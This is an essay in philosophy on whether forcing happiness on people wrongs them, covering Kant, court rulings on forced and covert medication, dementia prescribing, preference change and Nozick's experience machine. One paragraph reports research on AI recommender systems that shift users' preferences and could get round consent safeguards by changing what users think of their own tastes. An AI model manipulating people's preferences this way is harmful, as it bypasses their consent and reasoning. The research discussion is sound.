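In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he meant roughly the capacity to set goals and pursue them by reasoning. It isn't obvious how this applies to the woman, because the government is not exploiting her and only wants her to be happy.

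In Kant's example of a false promise, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender can't agree to this treatment, because the trick only works if he doesn't know about it. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard concludes that deception and coercion are the basic ways of using people, because neither gives the other person a chance to agree or refuse. The doctor and the government both bypass the person's reasoning in this sense. The doctor deceives the man with the coffee. The government asks the woman but proceeds despite her answer, and the wire works equally well whatever she said.

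Kant applied the idea to governments in a 1793 essay. He wrote that nobody may force him to be happy according to their own idea of happiness, and that a government that treated its citizens as a father treats his children would be the greatest despotism imaginable.

A Kantian can allow any amount of argument, even if it ends with the woman agreeing to the wire, because argument is addressed to her reasoning. Kantians can also defend treating a delirious patient without his consent if the treatment restores his ability to decide. It is harder to say what they should think about everyday influences on mood. A gloomy friend who hears a cheerful record can ask his host to turn it off. But nobody notices when a hospital paints its wards a soothing colour, and nobody thinks the painters have wronged the patients. The rule "Never go around a person's reasoning" is too broad, and needs at least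 some allowance for how large the effect is and how easily the person can resist it.

The hedonist will point out that the wire leaves the woman's reasoning intact, since she can argue, plan and do her job as well as before. The Kantian can reply that the wrong lies in disregarding a decision she made with her reason, not in damaging that reason. The hedonist then asks why a decision should matter apart from its effect on anyone's experience. This is their basic disagreement. The last case addresses whether Kant's reasons could move someone who cares nothing for them.

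All three principles forbid the programme however the preferences add up, so they protect the woman more strongly than counting preferences does. But under two of them the wrong still depends on her wishes, since neither her right over her body nor Mill's principle would forbid the operation if she asked for it. Kant's principle might forbid it even then, because he believed that people also have duties to themselves, and he criticised drunkenness and opium on that ground.

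### American law on forced medication

Courts have had to decide when the state may drug people who refuse, although the drugs in these cases treat psychosis and do not produce contentment. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Harper* (1990). Walter Harper, imprisoned for robbery in Washington State, had taken antipsychotic drugs voluntarily for years before refusing them in November 1982. Under the prison's policy, a psychiatrist could medicate an unwilling inmate only if the inmate had a mental disorder and was either gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm. A committee of people not then involved in the inmate's treatment had to approve. Staff medicated Harper against his will for about a year, then resumed after he spent a month elsewhere without the drugs and got worse.

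The Court agreed that Harper had a significant interest in avoiding unwanted drugs, but held that a state may force them on a seriously mentally ill prisoner if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment serves his medical needs. Harper had argued that the state should first have to find him incompetent, and then show that he would have consented if competent. The second requirement is close to a test of his idealised preference. The Court rejected it because it took no account of the state's interest in reducing the danger he posed. The Court also doubted that a single hearing could establish what a disturbed patient would have wanted.

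Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, disagreed. He wrote that overriding a competent person's refusal of treatment is degrading, and that drugging someone to alter his will and mind deprives him of liberty "in the most literal and fundamental sense". This is very close to the Kantian objection, but it applies better to the wire than to Harper's drugs, which the trial court had found were meant to help a patient organise his thoughts and become rational again.

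Some evidence in the judgment suggests that reviewers rarely say no, so the committee may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In a study of an Oregon hospital, independent doctors agreed with the decision to medicate in 95% of cases, and in an Ohio study the independent psychiatrist agreed every time. Internal reviewers were stricter, approving 75% and 67% of cases in two studies. The Court used these figures to argue that an outside reviewer would add little. The reviewers may have been right in all those cases, but the figures should worry anyone who relies on the exception for dangerous illness staying narrow.

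The other main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003). Charles Sell, a former dentist with a long history of delusions, faced charges of fraud and later of attempted murder. He refused antipsychotic drugs, and the government wanted to give them to him by force so that he would be fit to stand trial. Because the lower courts had found that he was not dangerous, the Court had to decide whether the trial alone could justify it. It set four conditions:

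- The government must have an important interest at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime.
- The drugs must be substantially likely to make the defendant competent, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would make the trial unfair.
- Less intrusive treatments must be unlikely to work about as well.
- The drugs must be medically appropriate, meaning that they are in the patient's best medical interest.

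The Court said cases meeting these conditions may be rare, and told judges to consider first whether other grounds justified medication, such as danger to others or a grave risk to the patient's own health. It overturned the order to medicate Sell, partly because nobody had properly examined whether the drugs would sedate him or stop him from reacting to events at his trial.

The government in jefftk's story could not meet either standard. The woman isn't ill or dangerous, and nobody needs her in court. The government would have to claim that her happiness is enough by itself to override her refusal, and neither judgment supports that claim. In *Sell*, the Court let Sell appeal before his trial because by the time of the trial he would already have undergone forced medication, "the very harm that he seeks to avoid", and an acquittal could not undo it. On this reasoning, the medication harms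 him whether or not things turn out well afterwards.

### Secret medication in England

English guidance deals more directly with the doctor who puts a drug in someone's coffee. NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatment, says in *When care home staff give medicines without a resident knowing* that staff should not do this to anyone who has the capacity to decide about her own care. Very occasionally, they may hide medicine in food or drink if the resident lacks that capacity and it is in her best interests. NICE's *Quality statement 6* says that care home staff, the prescriber, a pharmacist and someone who can speak for the resident should meet to decide this. If they agree to it, they should make a plan and review it regularly.

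The CQC, which regulates care services in England, tells staff to start from the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Under the Act, they must assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless there is evidence that she can't, and an unwise decision is not enough evidence. So even if refusing happiness is foolish, the woman's refusal wouldn't by itself show that she lacks capacity. The main exception is detention under the Mental Health Act, which allows doctors to treat some patients for a mental disorder even when they are capable of refusing.

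Garden Court Chambers' *Guidance on covert administration of medication* (2016) describes a case, considered by a court that year, in which a 92-year-old woman known as AG was challenging the authorisation that kept her in a care home. She had been secretly given drugs including promethazine, a sedating antihistamine, and diazepam, a tranquilliser. CASCAIDr's *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017) reports that neither her family nor her social worker appeared to have taken part in the decision, and that the drugs did not appear to have harmed her.

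District Judge Bellamy still called covert medication "a serious interference with a person's autonomy", as quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty*. Treatment without consent interferes with the right to respect for private life, so it is lawful only with proper safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The neighbour wants to make much the same objection about the man with the coffee, who also came to no harm.

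English judges sometimes approve plans to medicate patients by deception. Family Law's *Court of Protection approves administration of medication by deception* discusses another judgment from 2016, and stresses that such plans need particular scrutiny when they involve more than hiding a drug in food. In *A Local Authority v A & Ors*, the judge had to consider whether to keep a plan for secret medication from the patient's mother, even though she was a party to the case.

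### Drugs that calm people with dementia

Doctors have often used antipsychotics to calm people with dementia who are agitated or aggressive, and many of these patients can't give or refuse consent. In a 2009 report for the Department of Health, the psychiatrist Sube Banerjee estimated that about 180,000 people with dementia were taking antipsychotics each year. He thought that at most 36,000 of them benefited, and that the drugs caused about 1,800 extra deaths and 1,620 strokes and similar events a year.

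Official counts began later. Pulse's *Over 42,000 dementia patients on antipsychotics, show first data* reports that 42,991 people in England, or 9.4% of those on the dementia register, had an antipsychotic prescription during six weeks in the autumn of 2017. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* gives a figure of 42,942, or 10%, for February 2021, and another answer on the site gives 31,451 for the six weeks to the end of February 2023.

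These numbers are not comparable enough to show a steady fall. Banerjee estimated use over a whole year, and the 2023 figure leaves out people who also had a diagnosis of psychosis. NHS England's *Primary Care Dementia Data, June 2026* (2026) counts 516,230 people with a recorded diagnosis of dementia and warns that data from before October 2022 are not comparable with later data. None of the figures shows how many patients agreed to the drugs or knew they were taking them.

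Courses of treatment also tend to be longer than they should be. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Antipsychotic prescribing in dementia does not follow NICE guidance, study shows* describes a 2025 study of 9,819 people whose first course lasted a median of seven months, although NICE recommends one to three. Doctors may keep prescribing because they worry that the original symptoms will return, according to a comment in the same journal's *Stopping antipsychotics in patients with dementia reduces risk of fracture and delirium* (2026).

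These drugs do more to sedate people than to make them happy. A resident who has stopped shouting may be easier to look after without being any happier. A hedonist can object to much of this prescribing as strongly as anyone, since it produces little pleasure and some of the patients die. So the dementia figures are good evidence that people misuse the power to medicate others for those people's own good, but we can't tell from them whether it would be wrong to force real happiness on someone.

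The legal rules are more informative, because they would still apply if the drug were harmless and pleasant. They depend on whether the person can decide for herself, whether she is dangerous and whether she needs treatment. A safe drug that made a frightened woman with dementia feel content might well be in her best interests, and her carers could then give it to her lawfully, perhaps even in secret. Giving it to the healthy woman of thirty who had refused it would be illegal, however happy it made her.

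## The person who is grateful afterwards: a drug that changes what people want

Suppose the government replaces the wire with a drug that changes what people want as well as how they feel. The woman refuses this too, and officials give it to her by force. A week later she is content, remembers refusing, and thinks she was stubborn. She thanks the officials and turns down an antidote.

When the officials forced the wire on her, she could complain that they had ignored her wishes. Now she has no complaint, and they can say that nobody is happier with the programme than she is. The neighbour still thinks they wronged her, and says they should have respected her preferences. But the officials now seem able to appeal to her preferences too.

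### Why "respect her preferences" has no single answer

Suppose that before the drug the woman had ten desires, each of strength 3, and her life satisfied four of them, for a score of 12. The drug replaces them with ten new desires of the same strength, and her new life satisfies all of them, for a score of 30. But her new life satisfies only one of her old desires, so by those it scores 3. If her old life would have satisfied two of her new desires, it scores 6 by the new ones.

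| | Life without the drug | Life with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| By her old desires | 12 | 3 |
| By her new desires | 6 | 30 |

The drug left her 9 points worse off by her old desires and 24 points better off by her new ones. We could also judge each life by the desires she has while living it, which also favours the drug, by 30 points to 12. Each method counts her preferences correctly, so we can't choose between the methods just by deciding to respect her preferences.

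Parfit discussed a milder version of this problem. A man stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad that he did. This doesn't show that he chose the better evening, because he might have been just as glad to have gone to a party. Parfit's solution is to compare how he would feel about each choice if he had made it. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone out, reading gave him the better evening. This is a sensible way to compare evenings, but with the drug, the chemist could make drugging the woman count as better for her just by making her gladder about it than she would have been about being left alone.

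### The addictive drug

Parfit distrusted adding up satisfied desires to judge how well a life goes, and his main example was a daily injection of an addictive drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that your dislike of being an addict counts for 100 points against the injections over your whole life, and satisfying each morning's craving counts for 10 in their favour. By the tenth morning the injections have made up for the dislike, and after a year you are 3,550 points ahead. On the adding-up view, whoever injected you did you a favour, even though you regret the addiction throughout.

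Parfit considered not counting any desire that you would prefer not to have. That excludes an addict's cravings, but also a sufferer's desire for his pain to stop, since he would prefer not to have that desire either. It would follow, absurdly, that great pain isn't bad for him. So Parfit relied on global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole. You prefer not to be an addict, and you took the cravings into account when you formed that preference, so they don't count again.

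Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the example works. He finds it hard to imagine someone who badly wants an injection, knows he is getting it and goes on wanting it as it happens, but feels no pleasure. Parfit's own account of pleasure seems to rule this out, because it counts an experience as pleasant if the person wants it while having it. And if the injections are pleasant and harmless, the "addict" looks much like someone who craves a coffee every morning and always gets one. Heathwood compares the addict's regret to that of a person who regularly enjoys innocent pleasures but disapproves of them because of her severe religious upbringing. He thinks it would be best for her to lose the disapproval, but if she can't, she is better off enjoying the pleasures and putting up with the disapproval.

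Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking makes the example easier to imagine than Heathwood allows. But Heathwood seems right that regret shouldn't always be decisive, because a preference about one's whole life can be weak or foolish, like any other.

The woman's drug raises a more serious problem because it changes even her global preferences. The addict would rather not be addicted, both before the first injection and after it, so his global preference stays the same. Parfit thought that in countless real cases, too, the person would globally prefer the same thing "whichever way his actual life went". But the woman wanted a life without the drug before she took it, and now, thinking about her life as a whole, she is glad to have had it. Even if we count only global preferences, two rows of the table still conflict.

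Second-order preferences don't help either. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who has no children and expects to value parenthood much more once he adopts. He could ask himself which outlook he would rather have, but his answer is likely to change along with his outlook, so appealing to second-order preferences "pushes the problem back a step".

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, says much the same about idealised preferences. They depend partly on what sort of person someone is, and that can change. The woman knew the relevant facts before the drug and still knows them. We could make her ideal preferences stable by defining them as those she would have if she cared only about what is truly valuable, but then, as Bykvist points out, they would no longer depend on her own attitudes.

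### Counting her earlier preferences

One simple rule is to count the preferences she had before anyone interfered. Michael St. Jules, who writes about ethics, defends a similar rule with an example adapted from Arneson. A man loves his spouse and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He is offered a pill that would make him abandon all of them to live modestly and read about science all day. He would be happier and have more of his desires satisfied. In Arneson's version, the pill leaves him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Changing the new life to one of reading about science is useful because readers can't reject the pill just by looking down on that life.

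St. Jules thinks that if the man would rather keep his attachments, taking the pill would be worse for him. The new desires can't make up for the loss, because they will never exist unless he takes the pill. St. Jules favours satisfying people's preferences but is neutral about creating new ones in order to satisfy them. On this view, the 30 points in the woman's tally don't count in the drug's favour, but the fall from 12 to 3 counts against it.

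Earlier preferences do seem to take priority in some everyday cases. A gambler who decides to risk £50 may want to risk £500 once he sits down at the table, and most of us would side with his original plan. But Pettigrew suggests that we favour the earlier preference in cases of temptation partly because the change is brief. The gambler will probably agree with his original plan again the next morning, whereas the woman's change lasts.

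Heathwood has a good counterexample to the rule. A man prefers his usual food, which barely excites him, and has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine that he would love. The usual meal is better for him by his present preferences, which is hard to believe. St. Jules could answer that the man was already disposed to love the new food, since St. Jules counts dispositions people don't know they have. The pill is different because it gives the person who takes it dispositions he never had.

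This reply works less well for the man thinking of adopting. He has close friends and helps to run an evening club for disabled adults, and he prefers that life to a parent's. If he adopts, he will come to love the child and want to spend most of his time on her. He was probably not already disposed to prefer this, because becoming a parent may change what he cares about most. Yet few people would say that his earlier preferences alone settle whether adopting was good for him.

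The rule also has an unpleasant consequence for the woman herself. Suppose that, before the officials came, she wrote a letter asking her friends to give her the antidote if anyone ever drugged her, whatever she said afterwards. Anyone who counted only her earlier preferences would then have to hold her down again, this time to give her the antidote.

### Whether the drug replaces her with someone else

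A reader of jefftk's post gave another reason to ignore the new preferences. The reader argued that changing someone this deeply is almost the same as killing her and replacing her with a new person. This also deals with jefftk's example of the mother who drinks heavily while pregnant. Her child's later preferences count because he will exist whether or not she drinks, whereas the grateful woman will exist only if the government drugs the reluctant one. Leaving the reluctant woman alone therefore thwarts nobody's preferences, just as deciding not to conceive a child doesn't.

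This separates the two cases, but the claim that the drug kills the reluctant woman is hard to accept. She keeps her memories, her job and her family. St. Jules sees a similarity between changing people's desires and replacing the people themselves, but he denies that losing your most important preference makes you a completely different person. People fall in and out of love and remain the same people. And if the drug did kill the reluctant woman, the antidote would presumably kill the grateful one, so an official who regretted the first killing could undo it only by committing another.

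The philosopher Richard Chappell suggests a more moderate version, in which identity is a matter of degree. The more someone manipulates your values, the less the future person is you, so any gain in well-being has to outweigh that loss. This seems more plausible, but it means a sufficiently beneficial drug would still be good for the woman.

### Margo

Doctors face a case like the woman's letter when a patient with dementia has left instructions about their care. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She said she enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and he thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, while well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening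 illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin distinguished people's interest in enjoyable experiences from what he called their critical interests, which concern whether their lives are going well by their own standards. Margo could still enjoy herself, but he thought she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole. He concluded that her critical interests were still those she had when she signed the document, and that treating her would violate her autonomy. He allowed that there might be other reasons to treat her.

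The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people who sign such documents may know little about what living with dementia will be like. She also thought many people care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin supposed, and that doctors should give much more weight to the patient's current interests. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska objected to Dworkin's account of what patients lose. Many people with Alzheimer's can still think something is worth caring about, such as helping others, even if they can't grasp their lives as a whole. Jaworska thought this was enough for their present values to deserve respect.

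Dworkin's argument is much weaker when applied to the drugged woman, because it depends on Margo having lost the ability to think about her life as a whole. The drugged woman still has that ability, and she approves of her life, so his argument wouldn't justify forcing the antidote on her. But Margo's case doesn't help the officials either. Nobody gave Margo dementia, and a doctor who caused it to make her contented would have done something terrible, even if everyone ought to respect what she wants now.

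### Counting her later preferences

The opposite rule is to ask the person who has to live the life. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries, and married if she stays single. He argues that the prudent choice depends on how you would feel about a life while leading it, not on how you would feel about it while leading a different one.

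In his later paper, Bykvist applies a similar rule, which he calls diagonalism, to periods within one life. Suppose a young man rates his adventurous youth at 4 and the quiet old age he expects at 1. When he is old, he rates his youth at 1 and his old age at 2. Under diagonalism, only the rating he gives each period while living in it counts. That is 4 for his youth and 2 for his old age, so his youth was better for him. The answer is the same whether we ask when he is young or when he is old. The rule also implies that a period of life can't be good for you if you are indifferent to it at the time, however much you once looked forward to it.

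If we judge the woman's two possible lives in this way, the life with the drug is better, by 30 to 12, and the drug was good for her. Heathwood accepts this kind of conclusion. In his example, a billionaire offers you a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to you, and you could never see your family again. A pill would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for him, but he says he wouldn't contemplate choosing it. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, though he leaves open what makes the refusal rational. But if a person can reasonably turn down a life that would be better for him, it isn't enough for the officials to show that the drug made the woman better off.

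Counting later preferences has a worse problem as a rule about what we may do to other people. Suppose a rich man drugs his cook so that all she wants is to cook for him without pay, and she thanks him every morning. The rule would permit this, because it permits any change, however degrading, that makes the victim approve of it strongly enough.

Gratitude can still be good evidence in ordinary cases. The American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank-you theory" of involuntary treatment, which would justify treating some patients against their will if they could be expected to be grateful once they recovered. Suppose a surgeon removes a delirious man's appendix despite his protests, and he thanks her when the delirium passes. His thanks are some evidence that she treated him well, because he would have been furious if she had botched the operation. Psychiatric drugs are a harder case,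 since they may affect a patient's judgement as well as his illness. The woman's gratitude is even weaker evidence. It shows only that the drug works if the drug would have made her grateful for almost any life.

### Counting all of them

A natural compromise is to count every preference she has, whenever she has it. Pettigrew treats a person as a series of selves who have to make decisions together. He prefers to take a weighted average of how much her past, present and possible future selves value each outcome, though this leaves open how much weight each self should get.

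We can apply this to the woman by treating her as two selves, one before the decision and one after it. Her earlier self scores the life with the drug at 3, and her later self, who would live it, scores it at 30. Without the drug she keeps her old desires, so both selves score that life at 12. If the two selves have equal weight, the life with the drug averages 16.5, which is higher than 12. The life without the drug scores higher only if the earlier self has more than two-thirds of the weight.

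The officials could then use a stronger drug. If each new desire had a strength of 10, the later self would score her life at 100, and the earlier self would need about 91% of the weight to outweigh her. Unless the earlier self has all the weight, a strong enough drug would make drugging her score higher overall. Pettigrew could prevent this by putting every self's scores on the same scale, so that stronger desires give no advantage. But drugging her would still score higher at equal weights, because the drug satisfies all of the new desires, while her old life satisfied fewer than half of the old ones.

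Averaging is more attractive when people choose for themselves. The man thinking of adopting has good reason to consider the parent he would become, even if he isn't sure how much. It is less clear why the cook's future gratitude should give her employer any reason to drug her.

### Counting only the changes she accepts

Perhaps new preferences count only if the person accepted the process that produced them. The adoptive father agreed to become a parent, knowing that it would change him. The woman refused the drug, and the man with the coffee never had a chance to accept or refuse. The person must accept the process beforehand, because otherwise the drug could make them accept it.

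But people sometimes reject processes that would do them good. Imagine a man who grew up in a strict sect and objects to anything that might weaken his faith, including talking about religion with outsiders. A workmate argues with him at lunch anyway. Over the next year he loses his faith, leaves the sect and goes to university, and he is glad he did. The rule implies that his new preferences don't count and that we should still judge his life by the sect's standards.

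If he accepted the process by staying to listen at each step, the officials could get the same kind of acceptance from the woman by offering her a hundred weak doses instead of one strong one. She might agree to the first out of curiosity, and each dose would make her slightly more willing to take the next. By the end she would want everything the officials had planned for her. She would have accepted every step, though she would have refused the whole course on the first day.

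Researchers have met the same difficulties in work on AI, particularly on recommender systems, which choose the videos or songs people are shown. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that any test of acceptable influence should consider people's "preference-change preferences", their preferences about how their preferences form. These would typically allow learning but not subliminal influence or induced addiction. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on a user's tastes should ask for consent first. They admit that it might get round this safeguard by changing what the user thinks about having those tastes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose several limits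 on how AI systems may change people. One is that the person should endorse what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with, and the grateful woman's case would easily pass that test. Another limits how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. A strict enough limit would rule out both the single dose and the hundred weak ones, but it could also rule out large changes for the better. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is inadequate when their existing preferences involve addiction or violence.

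Asking whether someone accepted the process seems to help more in deciding what others may do to her than in deciding which life is better for her. The workmate gave the man from the sect arguments that he could consider and reject, which seems acceptable even though the man had objected to such conversations. The officials went ahead after the woman had heard their arguments and said no, and her gratitude doesn't give them the permission they lacked. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and repairs the brakes, you may be pleased, but you still didn't agree to lend it, and forgiving him would imply that he had done something wrong.

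On this view, the officials wronged the woman, even though she is now glad of what they did, because they ignored what she wanted at the time. It would be much harder to explain what was wrong if her society had shaped her from birth to want the drug, because then nobody would have ignored her wishes.

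## Nozick's experience machine: happiness by choice

When a person asks for artificial happiness and knows what it involves, no one is overriding their refusal. The best-known case of this kind is the experience machine, a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick devised to test whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel to them. For decades, most philosophers believed it refuted hedonism.

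### The offer

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain to give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head, thinking and feeling that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. A large library, compiled from other people's lives, helps you choose your experiences for the next two years. You then come out for ten minutes or ten hours, choose the next two years' worth, and go back in. While you are in the tank, you believe it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick sets aside the question of who would service the machines, and adds that a few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't put you off, given the lifetime of bliss to follow.

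Nozick thought we would refuse, and he gave three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank isn't any sort of person, whether brave, cowardly, kind or unkind. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a world people have made and cuts us off from any deeper reality. He noticed that this third reason could also count in favour of some drugs, since people who take psychedelics often believe they are reaching a deeper reality, while their critics regard the drugs as small experience machines.

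He then added other machines to see whether they would remove the reluctance. A transformation machine would make you as brave or kind as you wished, but he was sure that nobody would use it and then plug in. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live our lives for us. He suggested that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

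Nozick changed some details of the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). Friendly beings from another galaxy now run it, you can enter for the rest of your life, and you forget having done so. Staying for life is an improvement because some people refuse the original offer for a reason unrelated to reality. In one survey, 9% of those who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

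### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

We can set out the argument like this:

1. If hedonism is true, only the way a person's experiences feel can make his life better or worse for him.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than life outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for him.
4. Life in the machine would not be better for him.
5. So hedonism is false.

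Nozick's story guarantees the second premise, so the dispute is about the fourth. People's refusals don't prove it, because people often turn down things that would be good for them. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, discusses two ways of getting from the refusals to the premise, which he takes from Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten. The first is to assume that whatever matters for its own sake to the vast majority of reasonable people is valuable in itself. That assumption is too strong, because most people value wealth, and it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake.

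The better argument is based on what best explains the refusals. Most reasonable people say they prefer reality, and the best explanation may be that they value contact with reality for its own sake. The best explanation of why so many people value it may be that it really is good for them. Buscicchi thinks this version is more plausible but argues that it fails too.

A desire theorist can reject hedonism without the second of these inferences. If people want contact with reality for its own sake, the machine frustrates one of their strongest desires, which on the desire theory makes their lives worse. The desire theorist therefore only has to show that people do want this contact for its own sake, not that it would be good for someone who didn't want it. Experimenters have tried to test whether people have this desire.

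### Whether people just dislike change

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried this on 72 American undergraduates and published the results in 2010. In his story, which The Chronicle of Higher Education retold, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mistake, and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program in an experience machine. He then asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

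De Brigard told some of the students nothing about their real lives, and 54% of them chose to unplug. He told others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 13% chose to unplug. He told the rest that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50% chose to unplug.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, which Buscicchi also wrote, reports only the 13%. This makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was, because those students were comparing the machine with prison, and Nozick had said in 1989 that he wasn't asking whether the machine was preferable to something dire. The artists' answers are more interesting because they could have had both reality and a very comfortable life, yet half of them chose to stay in the machine.

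De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to remain as they are. Among the students who knew nothing about their real lives, nearly all should have left if they cared about reality above everything else, and nearly all should have stayed if they only disliked change. They split almost evenly, which suggests that both motives influenced them. But each group had only about 24 students, so the true share who would leave could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

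It also isn't clear that everyone who stayed was biased. Basil Smith, another philosopher, objected that people who leave De Brigard's machine lose their relationships, and his own experiments suggested that this loss may make the bias look larger than it is. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life the students knew, 59% stayed. In a similar story that stressed having to start again, 71% of Smith's more varied participants, from two countries, stayed. A man who learns that his wife and children are simulations may still find it unbearable to leave them. Staying could be a mistake, but his reason looks more like love than a general dislike of change.

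De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes much of the reluctance to status quo bias, but adds risk aversion as another cause. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. This parallel is weaker than it sounds, because Second Life's users know it is virtual and spend much of their time there with other real people.

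Weijers (2013) ran a larger study in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*. He surveyed first-year students in four marketing and philosophy classes, giving each student one of seven stories. Of the 79 who judged Nozick's original story, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Weijers also tried to write a story with as few sources of bias as possible. It asked whether a stranger called Boris should connect to a machine permanently. Boris had already spent half his life in one and had enjoyed himself most there, so neither choice would leave his life as it was. Of the students who judged this story, 55% chose the machine.

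Support for the machine therefore rose by about 40 points, but removing status quo bias explains only part of that rise. About 16 points came from cutting distracting details out of Nozick's story, 12 from having students choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and the last 12 from giving Boris a history in the machine. In an earlier run in 2011, this last change also raised support by about 12 points, from 48% to 60%.

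In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argues that status quo bias best explains why most people choose to stay in reality. Judging by his figures, it seems to be only part of the explanation. Even if we also count the 12 points from choosing for a stranger, the total of 24 points would have raised acceptance of Nozick's offer only from 16% to 40%. Weijers thought the Boris story gave no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

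In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr discusses people who reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. This might be a reasonable pair of choices, though some researchers take it as a sign of bias. People choosing for a stranger are not just less influenced by attachment to their own lives. They also know almost nothing about what the stranger cares about, so they might reasonably choose happiness for him, since nearly everyone wants it, while choosing reality for themselves because they know what they care about.

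### A pill instead of a machine

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven wondered whether people reject the machine because its tank and electrodes are strange and invasive. In their 2018 study, 29% of participants accepted the machine, 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences, and 89% accepted a pill that would improve their overall functioning.

A dislike of change alone doesn't easily explain this. Someone who takes the functioning pill also gives up life as he knows it, perhaps more than someone who takes the pleasure pill, yet hardly anyone minded. The participants can't have been especially afraid of pills either. Many of them must have cared about what the pill did, and preferred being able to do more over merely feeling better.

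The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the pleasure pill as a version of Nozick's machine, because the pill changes how people feel without hiding the world from them. The pill is therefore a poor test of whether people care about reality, but it is useful for thinking about the drug in the man's coffee. The man still works, knows his own family and remains the same sort of person. Nozick originally objected that the machine stops us from doing things, being someone and making contact with the world. The drug does none of this, so those three reasons give the neighbour little basis for objecting to it.

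Nozick's later book is more useful to her. In it he says that we want our important emotions to fit the facts, and that we want a life and a self to which happiness is a fitting response. A drug that kept the man content while his brother was dying would leave his beliefs about his brother accurate but break the connection between those beliefs and his mood. Nozick's view is much the same as the idea Schermer considered, that true happiness needs a reason and not just a cause. The 47% who refused the pleasure pill may have had something like it in mind, although we can't tell from the figures alone.

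### People who won't accept the story

A hedonist can also say that people aren't answering the question Nozick asked. In Weijers's survey, 34% of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as worrying that it might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said everyone could plug in. A further 10% seemed to imagine things that weren't in the story, but this group included people who called the machine "unnatural". Buscicchi's thesis counts that answer as exaggeration, but the encyclopedia article is fairer to them and says that artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

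Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the story in one of these ways, compared with 39% of other people, and that philosophers answered only slightly more consistently across different versions. The philosopher Ben Bramble, for example, has argued that the machine couldn't supply the full pleasures of love and friendship because artificial intelligence is too primitive. But Nozick's 1989 version expressly includes the experience of loving someone and being loved in return.

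These mistakes weaken the survey results but don't reverse them. If we discard every refusal that Weijers put in either group, about 44% of the 66, that still leaves roughly 37 people who chose reality, against 13 who chose the machine. The remaining refusals could have other faults, but we can't assume that all of them do.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that moral judgements also influence how people respond to the machine. Most people admire someone who helps others more than someone who spends his life in a tank, and may wrongly conclude that the helper is also better off. This is plausible, because people call someone less happy when they disapprove of how he lives. But it would not explain why a person who has no one left to help might still want his friendships to be real.

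### Silverstein's explanation of why we care about reality

In 2000, Matthew Silverstein accepted that people don't want to plug in but argued that this supports hedonism. In his view, all our other desires arise from the desire for pleasure. He argued that we came to care about reality because people who keep track of it generally end up happier, so when we refuse the machine, we are following a desire we developed by pursuing happiness.

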